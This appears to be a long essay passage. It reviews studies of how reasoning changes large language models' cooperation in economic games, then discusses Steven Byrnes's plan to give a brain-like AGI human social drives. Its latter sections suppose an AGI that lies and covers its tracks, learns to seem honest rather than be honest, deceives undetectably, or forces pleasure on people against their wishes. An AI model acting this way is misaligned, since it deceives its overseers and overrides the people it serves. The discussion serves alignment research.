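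The uncertainty about observers is a problem for the theory because a helper who doesn't look at the cost gives up real gains, and gets something in return only if partners notice and care. Some other evidence suggests that they do. Evans and Rand (2018), in a review of research on decision time, report that people consider quick cooperators more trustworthy than slow ones and use speed to predict whether someone will cooperate. In another study, participants who read about people returning lost wallets thought better of those who had not hesitated. However, these are judgements about brief descriptions or games with strangers, while the theory is mostly about long relationships, in which people can judge each other on much more than a few seconds' delay.

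### Quick thinkers and partners who can leave

The condition for the envelope game does not include the effort of thinking. Looking takes no effort in that game, and the helper avoids it only because of how the partner would respond. A mind that could think without effort and judged accurately would therefore lose the reason for cooperating out of habit, but it might still have a reason not to calculate where others could see.

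Tinbergen Institute's *PhD Lunch Seminars Amsterdam* describes a version of Jagau and van Veelen's model that contains both explanations. Players give up some of their payoff to think, as in Bear and Rand's model, but they can also observe whether the other player has thought, so they can choose ignorance strategically.

Cooperating without weighing the cost earns trust only if partners can tell that someone hasn't weighed it. Hoffman and colleagues assume that nobody can weigh the cost while appearing not to. They consider this realistic for people, because thinking slows a person down, widens their pupils and sometimes makes them stammer, and because collecting information often means asking for it. Someone who could work out the consequences of a favour in a tenth of a second would seem as spontaneous as someone who never thought about them, so speed would no longer be a useful cue of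 trustworthiness.

A helper who could look unnoticed would be in the right-hand column of the table, where waiting for the large temptation earns 31.1 instead of 10. But if partners knew that such helpers existed and couldn't identify them, they might reasonably refuse to deal with any helper. Honest helpers would then lose the relationship too, so they would have good reason to want others to be able to check how they decide.

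Partners also have to be able to leave. An employee with no other job to go to can see that their boss weighs every kindness, but the boss loses nothing by it. Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, show that the partner's option to leave can be enough even when the game is played only once, if the partner can leave after the helper has looked at the cost and before the helper acts.

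Added ability might also make the temptations larger. A helper who can do more with a partner's money or secrets gains more from betrayal, and once the average temptation exceeds the value of the relationship, the partner is no longer safe even with a helper who never checks how large the temptation is. A more capable person might also judge the cost of a favor without asking about it. A colleague who could guess a paper's length from its title would not need to ask how many pages it has before agreeing to read it.

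## Language models that reason before choosing whether to cooperate

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn to continue human text, and developers then train them further to give helpful answers and solve problems. Since late 2024, developers have released *reasoning models*, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In some of these models, users can turn the reasoning off or choose how much the model does. Researchers can therefore compare quick and slow decisions by the same model, without the time limits that many human participants fail to meet.

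Experiments on language models only partly test how reasoning affects human cooperation, because the models have no evolved drives. They learned their social behaviour from human-written text and from training that rewarded some answers over others, and they have no use for the points they win in a game. Their tendency to cooperate is more like the learned habit in the social heuristics hypothesis than like compassion. If Bear and Rand's model of that habit applies to them, reasoning should stop them from cooperating in one-shot games but not in lasting relationships.

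### Six games, with and without reasoning

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally answers without a separate reasoning stage. It contributed its points in 96 of 100 trials of a one-shot public goods game with four players. When it had to write out five or six steps of reasoning first, its cooperation fell by about 60%, and with fifteen steps it contributed in 33% of trials. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and choose again had a similar effect.

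GPT-4o generated these steps itself. In one trial, the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", although the prompt contained no instruction to pursue the model's own interest or anyone else's.

The researchers then compared four reasoning models with their closest non-reasoning counterparts. Three of the six games measure giving: the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. In the other three, a player can give up points to punish someone. The prompts set no goal and described future interaction as uncertain. The table shows the share of points each model gave away in the dictator game and how often it cooperated in the other two giving games.

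| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Dictator game | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 (OpenAI) | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking (Google) | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 (DeepSeek) | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → the same with extended thinking (Anthropic) | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

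Every figure in the table is lower with reasoning, but by very different amounts. DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning, while Claude cooperated almost every time with it. Claude is the only model in the table that the researchers tested with reasoning both off and on. The other three pairs are separate models, so part of the difference within each pair may come from training. The first experiment doesn't have this problem because it used only GPT-4o.

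Reasoning had no consistent effect on punishment. When one player had taken points from another, GPT-4o spent points to punish the taker in 98 of 100 trials, while the reasoning model o1 did so in 59. But the DeepSeek and Claude models punished more with reasoning in some games and less in others.

Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less. GPT-4o gradually contributed less in response, and o1 contributed somewhat more. Cooperation still ended below 50% in groups with two of each model. Groups of only o1 earned 740 points on average, compared with 3,932 for groups of only GPT-4o.

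However, the researchers deliberately did not tell the models that there would be more rounds, so o1 could learn this only as the game went on. The result is therefore weak evidence about how reasoning affects lasting relationships.

### A public goods game with rewards and punishments

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game in which players could enforce cooperation. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round they received 20 tokens, and the experimenters multiplied their contributions by 1.6 before sharing them out. Before contributing, each agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to add one to another member's total or remove three from it. The prompts again gave the agents no goal.

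| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Share contributing 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 30% |

In the experiment this game is based on, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average. The first two models in the table do not reason before answering, and the others do. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models worse at cooperating. They also find that models that failed to cooperate typically justified their choices by their own gain.

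Their results for o3-mini do not fit this conclusion well. It is the only model they tested with different amounts of reasoning, and it contributed more on average when it reasoned more. But with high effort it earned 37 tokens per round, fewer than the 40 that each agent would have received if nobody had contributed, presumably because the agents spent so much on punishing one another. Llama and o1-mini come from different companies and differ in far more than reasoning, so we can learn little about the effect of reasoning by comparing them.

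### Twenty-five models and seven providers

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven providers on 38 games, ten of which measured cooperation. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included the number of rounds. Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The four larger Anthropic models were all close to 70%, while GPT-5 Mini was below 7%.

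Reasoning made little difference here. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without reasoning and 39.3% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model cooperated slightly more than its non-reasoning model (36.6% against 31.0%).

Affonso concludes that the provider explains more of the variation in cooperation than a model's size, reasoning or generation, but the evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% among OpenAI's eight models and from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's six. A rough calculation, which is not in the study but uses its published averages, indicates that the provider accounts for about 40% of the variation between models. But randomly sorting the same models into seven groups of the same sizes would account for about 25% on average.

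The models also faced different opponents. The larger Anthropic models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while the small OpenAI models also played other language models, some of which rarely cooperated. This difference does not explain the behaviour of GPT-5 Nano, which cooperated only 2.1% of the time even when its partner had just cooperated, compared with 92.8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

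### Why the same models defect elsewhere

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, got very different results from some of the same models. They used four one-shot dilemmas and told each model to maximise its own points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a small Qwen model from Alibaba defected almost every time. Gemini 3 Flash did so with reasoning on or off. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated often, about half the time in three of the four dilemmas.

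The researchers then changed the rules in ways that, in theory, let selfish players cooperate. Under one rule, players could let a mediator choose for them using a plan everyone could see, such as cooperating only if the others had also handed over their decision. Under another, they could sign contracts that made payments depend on what each player did. The table shows the average share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved.

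| Rule | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| One round, nothing added | 7% |
| New partner each round, with that partner's record and the records of earlier partners | 23% |
| New partner each round, with that partner's record only | 32% |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

The models most often justified cooperating by their own gain. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common, repetition, mediators and contracts each brought the population to 99% or more of the possible gain. (The extra records of earlier partners made things worse, although in theory they should help to sustain cooperation.)

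Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 69% of the time in Affonso's games and Gemini 3 Flash 57%, yet both defected almost every time in these dilemmas. Different model versions cannot be the reason, since both studies tested these two models. The set-ups differed in at least two ways:

| Study | Rounds | Goal in the prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Shirado, main comparison | 1 | none | from almost no cooperation to almost complete |
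| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | 15 | none | mixed, lowest for o1-mini |
| Affonso | mostly 10 | none | 1.5% to 71.5% |
| Tewolde and colleagues, nothing added | 1 | own points | almost no cooperation by recent models |

The number of rounds explains much of the conflict. When Tewolde's group repeated the games with the same partner, Claude and Gemini achieved more than 60% of the possible gain while still following the instruction to maximise their own points. The effect of that instruction alone is less clear. Claude 3.7 cooperated in one-shot games without a stated goal, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 defected when told to maximise its points, but these are different models. Testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one-shot games without a stated goal would help settle this.

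### Remembering more of the past

Reciprocity depends on knowing what the other player did. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether more memory helps models cooperate. Seven models played four games of up to 500 rounds, and the number of past rounds they could see varied from none to 80. The researchers told the models to aim for long-term reward and said that each round had a 99% chance of leading to another.

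Most of the models defected in most of the games when they had no record of earlier rounds. Seeing one or two rounds usually raised cooperation sharply, but longer records reduced it in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two rounds and 21% when it could see 80.

The researchers suspected that seeing old defections in the record led the models to keep defecting. To test this, they kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which everyone had cooperated. Cooperation largely recovered, so the record's content had reduced cooperation more than its length had.

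Cooperation generally fell less when the models had to choose without writing out any reasoning. In one of the four games, Llama 3.3 70B, given an 80-round record, cooperated every time without reasoning but only 6.9% of the time with it. In the other three games, it cooperated every time even with reasoning.

Liu and colleagues also reversed the effect by giving Mistral-7B, a small model, extra training on examples of forward-looking reasoning about the public goods game. With an 80-round record, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game and from 35% to 100% in a trust game it had not trained on. They chose the examples for their style of reasoning rather than the decision reached, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned just to cooperate.

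### Reputation, and the last round

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, compared three older models without reasoning to three newer ones with it. Each played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner. Before the game, the researchers described the partner as cooperative or competitive, or gave no information, and after each round they showed the model a picture of the partner's face.

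The newer models cooperated 62% of the time with partners who had a good reputation and 42% with those who had a bad one. They cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones, so the partner's behavior had a much larger effect than reputation did. Overall, the newer models were no less cooperative than the older ones. Claude's average stayed at about 57%, while OpenAI's rose from 43% for GPT-4o to 54% for GPT-5.2.

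As a check, the researchers used a game in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. The older models cooperated about 60% of the time, often because they were trying to match their partner, while the newer ones always cooperated. Some of what looked like social behaviour in the older models may therefore have been a failure to understand the game. De Melo and colleagues point out that the two groups also differed in size and training, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference.

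The last round is a useful test of whether models cooperate when nobody can retaliate. With generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. In Affonso's games, which gave no information about reputation, Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation fell from 54% in round nine to zero in round ten.

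### Does reasoning change the goal or serve it?

The results only partly support the simplest interpretation, that reasoning removes a cooperative default. GPT-4o's decline in the public goods game fits it well, but o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, reasoning made little difference in Affonso's three comparisons, and Gemini 3 Flash defected in one-shot games without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even their non-reasoning models on text written by reasoning models. If so, defecting in one-shot games may itself have become the default.

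Another possibility is that reasoning serves whatever goal the prompt implies. This would explain why models that defect in a one-shot dilemma cooperate when a contract makes cooperation worthwhile. Two other studies fit this explanation. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), DeepSeek's reasoning model cooperated 100% of the time when gossip about past behaviour made cooperation advantageous, while a non-reasoning Gemini model did so 60% of the time in one game and 23% in another. Without gossip, the reasoning models did not cooperate. *SODE* (2026) reports that describing the game as long made a reasoning model cooperate more steadily with generous partners but hardly affected a non-reasoning model.

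Reasoning can produce cooperation in a one-shot game. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told models how similar their decision-making was to the other player's. At 0% similarity, six of the nine models defected every time, and at 100% they all cooperated. They reasoned that a very similar player would probably make the same choice, so cooperating would earn them more. Concern for the other player hardly appeared in their reasoning.

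But the prompt cannot be the whole explanation. Given the same prisoner's dilemma prompt, Claude 3.7 with reasoning cooperated 96% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 3%. This difference suggests that training gives each model a disposition, which the model then uses reasoning to act on. The contrast between Claude's and GPT-5.2's last rounds also fits this explanation, as does the retraining of Mistral-7B.

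But a trained disposition may not be very stable. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that changing only the size of the payoffs altered how often five commercial models cooperated. When no payoff was larger than 1, all five cooperated more if told to be selfish than if told to be cooperative. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), the wording of a suggested default affected choices in two dilemmas more than the model used did. According to *Exploit or conform?* (2026), some models reason longer before cooperating and others before defecting. When the prompt gave weight to community norms and most of the community believed in cooperation, models reasoned markedly longer before defecting. It is hard to call either choice a model's intuition if a few sentences in the prompt can reverse which one takes less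 reasoning.

On balance, training and the prompt seem to determine a model's goal, and reasoning helps it work out how to achieve that goal in a particular game. This reasoning led several models from 2024 and early 2025 to stop cooperating in one-shot games. There is little evidence that reasoning makes models less cooperative in general.

A better experiment would test several models and separately vary how much they reason, whether they are told to maximise their own points, the group's total or given no goal, and how many rounds they play. If reasoning simply removes a cooperative default, more reasoning should lower cooperation even when the goal is the group's total. If reasoning helps models pursue the goal in the prompt, it should lower cooperation in one-shot games when the goal is selfish and raise it when the goal is the group's total. If training determines how cooperative a model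 is, the differences between models should be as large after long reasoning as after short, and retraining should change their behaviour more than extra reasoning does. Existing studies cover only parts of this design.

### Points, faces and drives

These experiments cannot show what reasoning would do to a social drive, because as far as anyone knows, a model that stops cooperating after working out the payoffs is not acting against any drive. An agent with a drive like compassion would want its partner to do well, so it would have to consider the partner's losses when reasoning about how to get what it wants. In the time-pressure replication, people still gave generously when they had time to think.

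The Claude models' cooperation in the last round looks like that of an agent that values cooperating for its own sake, and Affonso suggests that training may have made them value it this way. But Affonso also acknowledges that the models may not tend to reason backwards from the end of the game. Their written explanations can't show which is true because, as de Melo and colleagues note, such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its decision. GPT-5 Nano's near-total defection also doesn't imply that a capable agent with social drives would do the same.

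The older models cooperated more with partners whose pictured faces showed cooperative emotions. For the newer models, the faces made no overall difference, though they had some effect when a partner's reputation and behaviour conflicted. De Melo and colleagues think that these newer models used the faces as evidence of what the partner would do next, and largely ignored them when they had better evidence. A compassionate person might also stop using a partner's face to predict the next move, but could still be distressed to see the partner unhappy.

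## A proposal to give an AGI human-like social drives

Language models have no innate drives, but designers of a different kind of AI could try to build some in. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has spent years trying to work out how people come to care about one another. He hopes programmers could then give similar motives to an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the full range of human intellectual work. He has in mind a *brain-like AGI*, which would learn and make decisions in broadly the same way as the human brain.

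Nobody has built an AGI. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) sketches how someone might give one such drives. Byrnes writes that he hates his favourite version of the plan and expects it to fail, but that every other plan he can think of seems worse.

### A learner and its reward function

Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The learning system, which includes the cortex, starts life with almost no knowledge and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains drives that the genes specify. It issues rewards, for example when a hungry person eats. The learning system learns from these rewards, so the person comes to want whatever they were thinking about just before a reward arrived.

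Like a human brain, a brain-like AGI would have a learning system and a reward function, and its programmers could write any reward function they liked. Byrnes imagines a team that already has a powerful learning system and asks him what reward function to give it. He assumes that the team's first attempt produces a "ruthless sociopath" that lies and covers its tracks whenever this brings more reward. Since some humans are kind and honest, he looks to people for a better reward function.

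The plan matters only if AGI resembles a brain. According to a sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk, Byrnes doesn't expect large language models to reach general intelligence, but many AI researchers think they could. If those researchers are right, his model of the brain would be of little use for AI safety.

### Which drives to copy

In *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he traces much of human social life to four kinds of reward. Which one a person gets depends on whether they see someone as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that someone is thinking about them. For two people called Ann and Ben, the rewards are:

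| | Ben is not thinking about Ann | Ben is thinking about Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Ann sees Ben as a friend | *Sympathy Reward*: she feels good when he is happy and bad when he suffers | *Approval Reward*: she feels good when he thinks well of her and bad when he thinks badly of her |
| Ann sees Ben as an enemy | *Schadenfreude Reward*: she feels good when he suffers | *Provocation Reward*: she enjoys picking a fight with him |

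Byrnes would copy Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and leave out the other two. The simplest way would be to keep the AGI's setting for other people permanently at "friend". He thinks an AGI without spite could still oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims. He would also leave out bloodlust, teenage angst and status-seeking, and he sees no use in an AGI for the drives behind play, loneliness or romantic love.

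In Byrnes's theory, however, people read each other's feelings by briefly simulating them, so an AGI that lacked spite, a major human emotion, might simulate people badly. He thinks an AGI may need a little spite, perhaps only during training, unless engineers find a way around the problem.

### How Ben's happiness becomes rewarding to Ann

Byrnes explains a puzzle about innate social drives in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. Suppose Rita makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks Ann is stupid. To understand the insult, Ann needs concepts of politics, conversation and Rita, all of which she learned during her life. Her genes can't specify in advance which neurons will store these concepts. Yet an innate circuit somehow responds to the insult and makes her feel bad.

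*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) proposes a solution. Suppose Ann sees her friend Ben open a letter with good news:

1. Innate detectors in Ann's brainstem respond to simple cues such as a face, a voice or a way of walking, and signal that she is thinking of a person.
2. For a fraction of a second, this signal stops her attending to her own bodily feelings. If her cortex represents any feeling at that moment, it is probably one that she associates with Ben.
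3. Another part of her brain has learned, from her own experience, to recognise pleasure and displeasure. It responds to the feeling she associates with Ben in the same way, which tells the steering system roughly how he seems to feel.
4. Because Ann sees Ben as a friend, the steering system rewards her if he seems pleased and punishes her if he seems displeased. The effect is stronger if the encounter feels important to her.

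After enough of these rewards, Ann wants Ben to be happy for its own sake. But a learned want normally fades if the reward stops coming, so Byrnes has to explain why this one lasts. He compares it to the fear of a large spider. If only the sight of the spider were unpleasant, people would learn to solve the problem by closing their eyes. They stay afraid because part of the brain has learned which thoughts go with spiders, and those thoughts can now set off the innate alarm by themselves. Similarly, the thought of Ben being miserable in another city can alone trigger real displeasure in Ann. Byrnes thinks this is also largely why moral principles about people we will never meet can seem good or bad.

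Ann could still avoid the displeasure by not thinking about Ben. Byrnes finds it obvious why people look away from suffering, and more puzzling why they sometimes don't. He thinks it's partly because people like to see themselves as compassionate, since others would admire them for it. Sympathy Reward therefore seems to depend on Approval Reward to keep people's attention on those who suffer.

### From approval to pride

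Approval Reward comes from the same circuit. Eye contact is one of the strongest triggers for the detectors, and when Ben looks Ann in the eye he is usually thinking about her. Many of her rewards therefore come when Ben is pleased and thinking about her, so she learns to want him to be pleased with her. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes derives several familiar motives from this, including the wish to help, the wish for credit, the fear of blame and the desire to follow the norms of admired people.

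Thoughts alone can trigger the reward, so Ann doesn't need Ben to be there. She can tidy the kitchen, imagine him seeing it and immediately get a faint version of the same pleasure. Byrnes guesses that some people have such thoughts 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing, and he identifies the resulting feeling as pride.

Over the years, this affects which motives people regard as their own. Byrnes imagines someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If their friends admire well-read people, they will probably see reading as what they truly want and their walks as mere restlessness. With friends who admire the outdoors, they would identify with the walks instead and see reading as an addiction. People use willpower to follow the motives they identify with, and would strengthen those motives if they could alter their own minds. That would matter a great deal for an AGI, which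 might be able to rewrite its own code.

Byrnes wants an AGI to have this kind of pride but not to seek status. But by his account both come from Approval Reward, so leaving out that drive to prevent status-seeking would remove the pride too. He has to find a way to build an AGI that is proud of being honest but doesn't mainly want applause.

### Two routes to pride in honesty

Byrnes describes two routes by which people can come to take pride in something, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. In the *person-first* route, Bob admires people who love wine, so he takes it up to win their approval. In the *desire-first* route, Bob loves drinking wine, so he warms to people who talk about it enthusiastically, starts to admire them, and is proud to be someone they would admire.

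For an AGI, the person-first route looks easy because programmers could choose whose approval it wants. Suppose they choose a scrupulous man called Hugh. Hugh will express approval both when the AGI is honest and when it only looks honest. Byrnes expects the AGI to learn to seem honest, which he thinks is easier to learn than honesty because Hugh's reactions depend directly on it.

Byrnes prefers the desire-first route. The AGI would innately dislike being confused and enjoy understanding things. It should then come to admire people who think clearly and explain what they find, and take pride in doing the same. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It would read everything, try to work out how people could protect themselves from dangerous AI, and tell them what it concluded, whether or not they liked it.

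Byrnes believes his own scruples about honesty developed this way, and admits he may like the idea partly because it is familiar. His introspection is weak evidence for a general mechanism, and many people who love solving puzzles are still willing to lie.

### Motives that knowledge would correct

The desire-first route may also work through the pleasure of sharing one's own interests. Byrnes describes an eight-year-old boy who begs an adult to watch him beat the final opponent in a video game. The adult says he doesn't care, but gives in and watches, then says he still doesn't care. The boy beams and thanks him.

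In 2025, Byrnes attributed this to the *typical mind fallacy*, the mistake of assuming that other people feel as we do. On this account, the boy enjoys sharing the game because he wrongly believes the adult is enjoying it too. An intelligent AGI would soon notice that its listeners were bored, so it would lose a motive that depended on this mistake.

By 2026, Byrnes was leaning towards a different explanation, in which thoughts interfere with each other. Perhaps the boy's own excitement about the game gets mixed up with his thought of the adult watching, and his reward circuit responds to the mixture regardless of what he believes about the adult. A motive that arises this way could persist in an AGI that knew exactly how bored its listeners were. Sexual aversion between stepsiblings likewise seems to persist even though they know they are not related.

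Byrnes gives evidence on both sides. He notes that children become less likely to press their interests on others as they grow up and understand people better, which suggests that belief plays some part. But he also says that when he writes, he still feels that readers are as excited as he is by every technical detail, even though he thinks they probably aren't. He considers the question very important and has not settled it.

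### How much of this is established

Byrnes considers the division between learning and steering in his theory "rock-solid" and is fairly confident that people briefly simulate each other's feelings. But he calls his proposed circuit for compassion speculative, and oversimplified at best. As far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that are supposed to mark other people as friends or enemies.

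Other researchers dispute even the parts Byrnes is sure of. He thinks the cortex learns its concepts from scratch, whereas he says most evolutionary psychologists believe that genes build some of them in. The Asterisk essay cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which fits the idea that evolution put most of its detailed instructions there. Other laboratories have identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that affect loneliness and mating. These findings are good evidence that some social drives are innate, but they don't test whether human compassion depends on a brief simulation. The essay suggests that refining and testing the details would require huge brain-mapping projects and would probably take more than a few years even then.

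Rats will free a trapped rat if they are on friendly terms with it, but this may not support the theory. Byrnes himself points out that the behavior could have a simpler cause, such as an innate liking for the squeaks of a happy rat.

The theory is also still changing. In June 2026, Byrnes added a note to *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, his earlier account of why people want to be liked, saying that very little of it still seemed worth reading. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (Sarma, Hay and Safron, 2017) had already called for firmer foundations for the neuropsychology of human values. An AGI's designers would need these foundations because they could otherwise build a mistake about the circuit into the reward function.

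### Caring about the wrong beings

Sympathy Reward depends on crude cues for what counts as a person, such as faces, speech and soft touch. These cues lead people to care about their families and not about bacteria, but people differ on cases in between, such as whether to care about the feelings of flies.

An AGI with similar cues might care as little about people as most people care about bacteria, or it might care so much about teddy bears that it spends resources on their welfare that people need. Byrnes thinks Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the chatbot LaMDA because he believed it was sentient, made the second kind of mistake. Exaggerated cues, like the supernormal stimuli that fool gulls, could make such mistakes worse.

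Better cues would not completely solve the problem, because people also have a motive to misjudge who deserves sympathy. Someone who finds another person's suffering unpleasant can feel better by deciding that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant, hardly human or actually fine. Byrnes thinks people do all of these. An AGI that reasoned well might also be good at finding such excuses.

He does not reach a verdict on this problem, but he suggests a partial remedy. Engineers could replace the brain's cruder detectors with ordinary software, which can already recognise human faces and voices. He leans towards tuning it only to people and relying on their wish to see animals treated well. He says people mostly do wish this when it requires no sacrifice, but that may not be enough to protect farm animals.

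One commenter on the 2026 post worries about a subtler version, in which an AGI recognises everyone as a person but cares far less about those who are geographically or ideologically distant from it. For example, an AGI built to protect one country might give foreigners very little weight, and no face detector would prevent that.

### Honesty when nobody could find out

Byrnes discusses the next problem as a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist on his shoulders. It starts with what happens when he is tempted to lie: he pictures himself being caught and feeling ashamed.

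The pessimist says that this picture comes to mind only because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could think of lies that nobody would detect, and then nothing would hold it back. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains to make them adore it even more. On this view, Approval Reward makes people cooperate when they have roughly equal power and can shame one another, but it would not restrain a machine with power over everyone.

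The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to someone who cannot see them, such as Jesus or even a cartoon character. Nobody can brainwash a cartoon character, so this motive gives people no reason to seize power over their judge. Byrnes also notices that he fears being caught in a lie even when the other person would hardly mind it. But he is happy to annoy people by disagreeing in public, as long as he is sure he is right. He concludes that he mainly wants to live up to his idea of himself as honest.

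The pessimist doubts that such pride can last without some real approval and risk of exposure. People do start behaving irrationally or badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist adds that if people do need occasional reminders, engineers might be able to adjust whatever creates that need.

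The pessimist answers that there is a danger whether or not an AGI keeps learning from people's reactions. If it does, it will eventually meet situations in which people approve of the wrong thing, and will learn the wrong lesson. If it stops, its old reactions will gradually lose their original meaning as its understanding of the world changes. Byrnes thinks designers will mostly have to accept the first danger.

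He tentatively concludes that some motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop through something like the desire-first route. He is more confident that fear of being caught would not be enough, because a ruthless AGI with only that fear would wait until it had a really good plan.

The evidence for this verdict is weak. Lee is only one man, and as Byrnes acknowledges, he did not have absolute power. *Social drives 2* also gives the pessimist some support. It says a person may avoid breaking a norm in secret because the situation feels a little like earlier ones in which they were caught, but it claims only that this works in the short term. An AGI with long experience of never being caught might gradually lose that feeling. Its honesty would then depend on pride that lasts without outside approval, and so far the main evidence that such pride is possible is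 how Byrnes feels about his own honesty.

### Happiness against people's wishes

The third problem is that Sympathy Reward makes an agent want other people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure, regardless of what else those people want. A powerful AGI with only this drive might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, or replace humanity with something that feels pleasure more efficiently. Byrnes thinks people feel a weak pull in this direction too. Someone with a very unhappy friend might be tempted to slip a magically effective antidepressant into the friend's drink, if one existed. Approval Reward usually stops people from acting on this temptation, because they take pride in respecting one another's wishes.

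The pessimist fears that the wish for pleasure would eventually win because norms can change. An AGI might never break a norm, yet keep nudging norms towards accepting the heroin drips, perhaps without consciously planning it. Human culture has changed a lot this way, with little forethought. The optimist answers that culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, and that an AGI that took pride in respecting people's wishes could foresee the combined effect of its nudges and stop.

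The pessimist then accuses the optimist of inconsistency, for first calling pride safe because it isn't about achieving some future outcome, and now relying on it to protect the future. The optimist sees no contradiction, since people care about the whole story of their lives, including how they behave now and what comes of it. The pessimist objects that these two concerns will still conflict, and that nobody has shown that the concern for the future would be strong enough.

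The optimist's last argument is that some intermediate strength of Sympathy Reward should do some good without crushing the AGI's other motives. If it is extremely strong, the AGI will force pleasure on everyone, and if it is extremely weak, it will have no effect. The pessimist more or less accepts this, but points out that nobody knows the right strength. Byrnes concludes that the problem is not unsolvable in principle, but that an AGI could easily fail in this way in practice.

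The right strength for Sympathy Reward may change as the AGI becomes more capable, which the argument for a middle strength doesn't take into account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drugging people against their will would lower the AGI's pride by 100 points, and that it values each unit of pleasure at one point. If its best plan for drugging people would create 50 units of pleasure, it refuses. If it later finds a plan that would create 5,000, it goes ahead, even though neither drive has changed. (For the simulated foragers, too, the best reward depended on how far ahead they could plan.) The AGI might still refuse if its shame grew with the number of people it drugged, or if no amount of pleasure could make up for overriding their wishes. But choosing a middle strength for Sympathy Reward would not by itself produce either of these conditions.

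### Beyond the range of human experience

Byrnes argues that an AGI will not be like a human being in every respect, so people could not rely on their long experience of one another to predict its behaviour. It will probably not grow up in a human body or a human community, its designers will probably copy the social drives imperfectly, and it could have ten times as many simulated neurons as would fit in a skull. To show that it was safe, its designers would need to understand in detail how drives and experience combine to produce human morals, which nobody yet does.

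Byrnes sees no obvious link between intelligence and kindness in people. He gives two brilliant people as examples: the mathematician Emmy Noether, who was good as far as he can tell, and the physicist William Shockley, whom he considers awful. Even if there were a reliable link among people, he would hesitate to extend it to a mind far outside the human range.

He still sees human experience as a useful source of warnings, and gives this as one reason to imitate people instead of inventing something entirely new. But human failures are a better guide to what might go wrong in an AGI than human successes are to what will go right. The AGI might also fail in ways that no person ever has.

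### Raising an AGI among people

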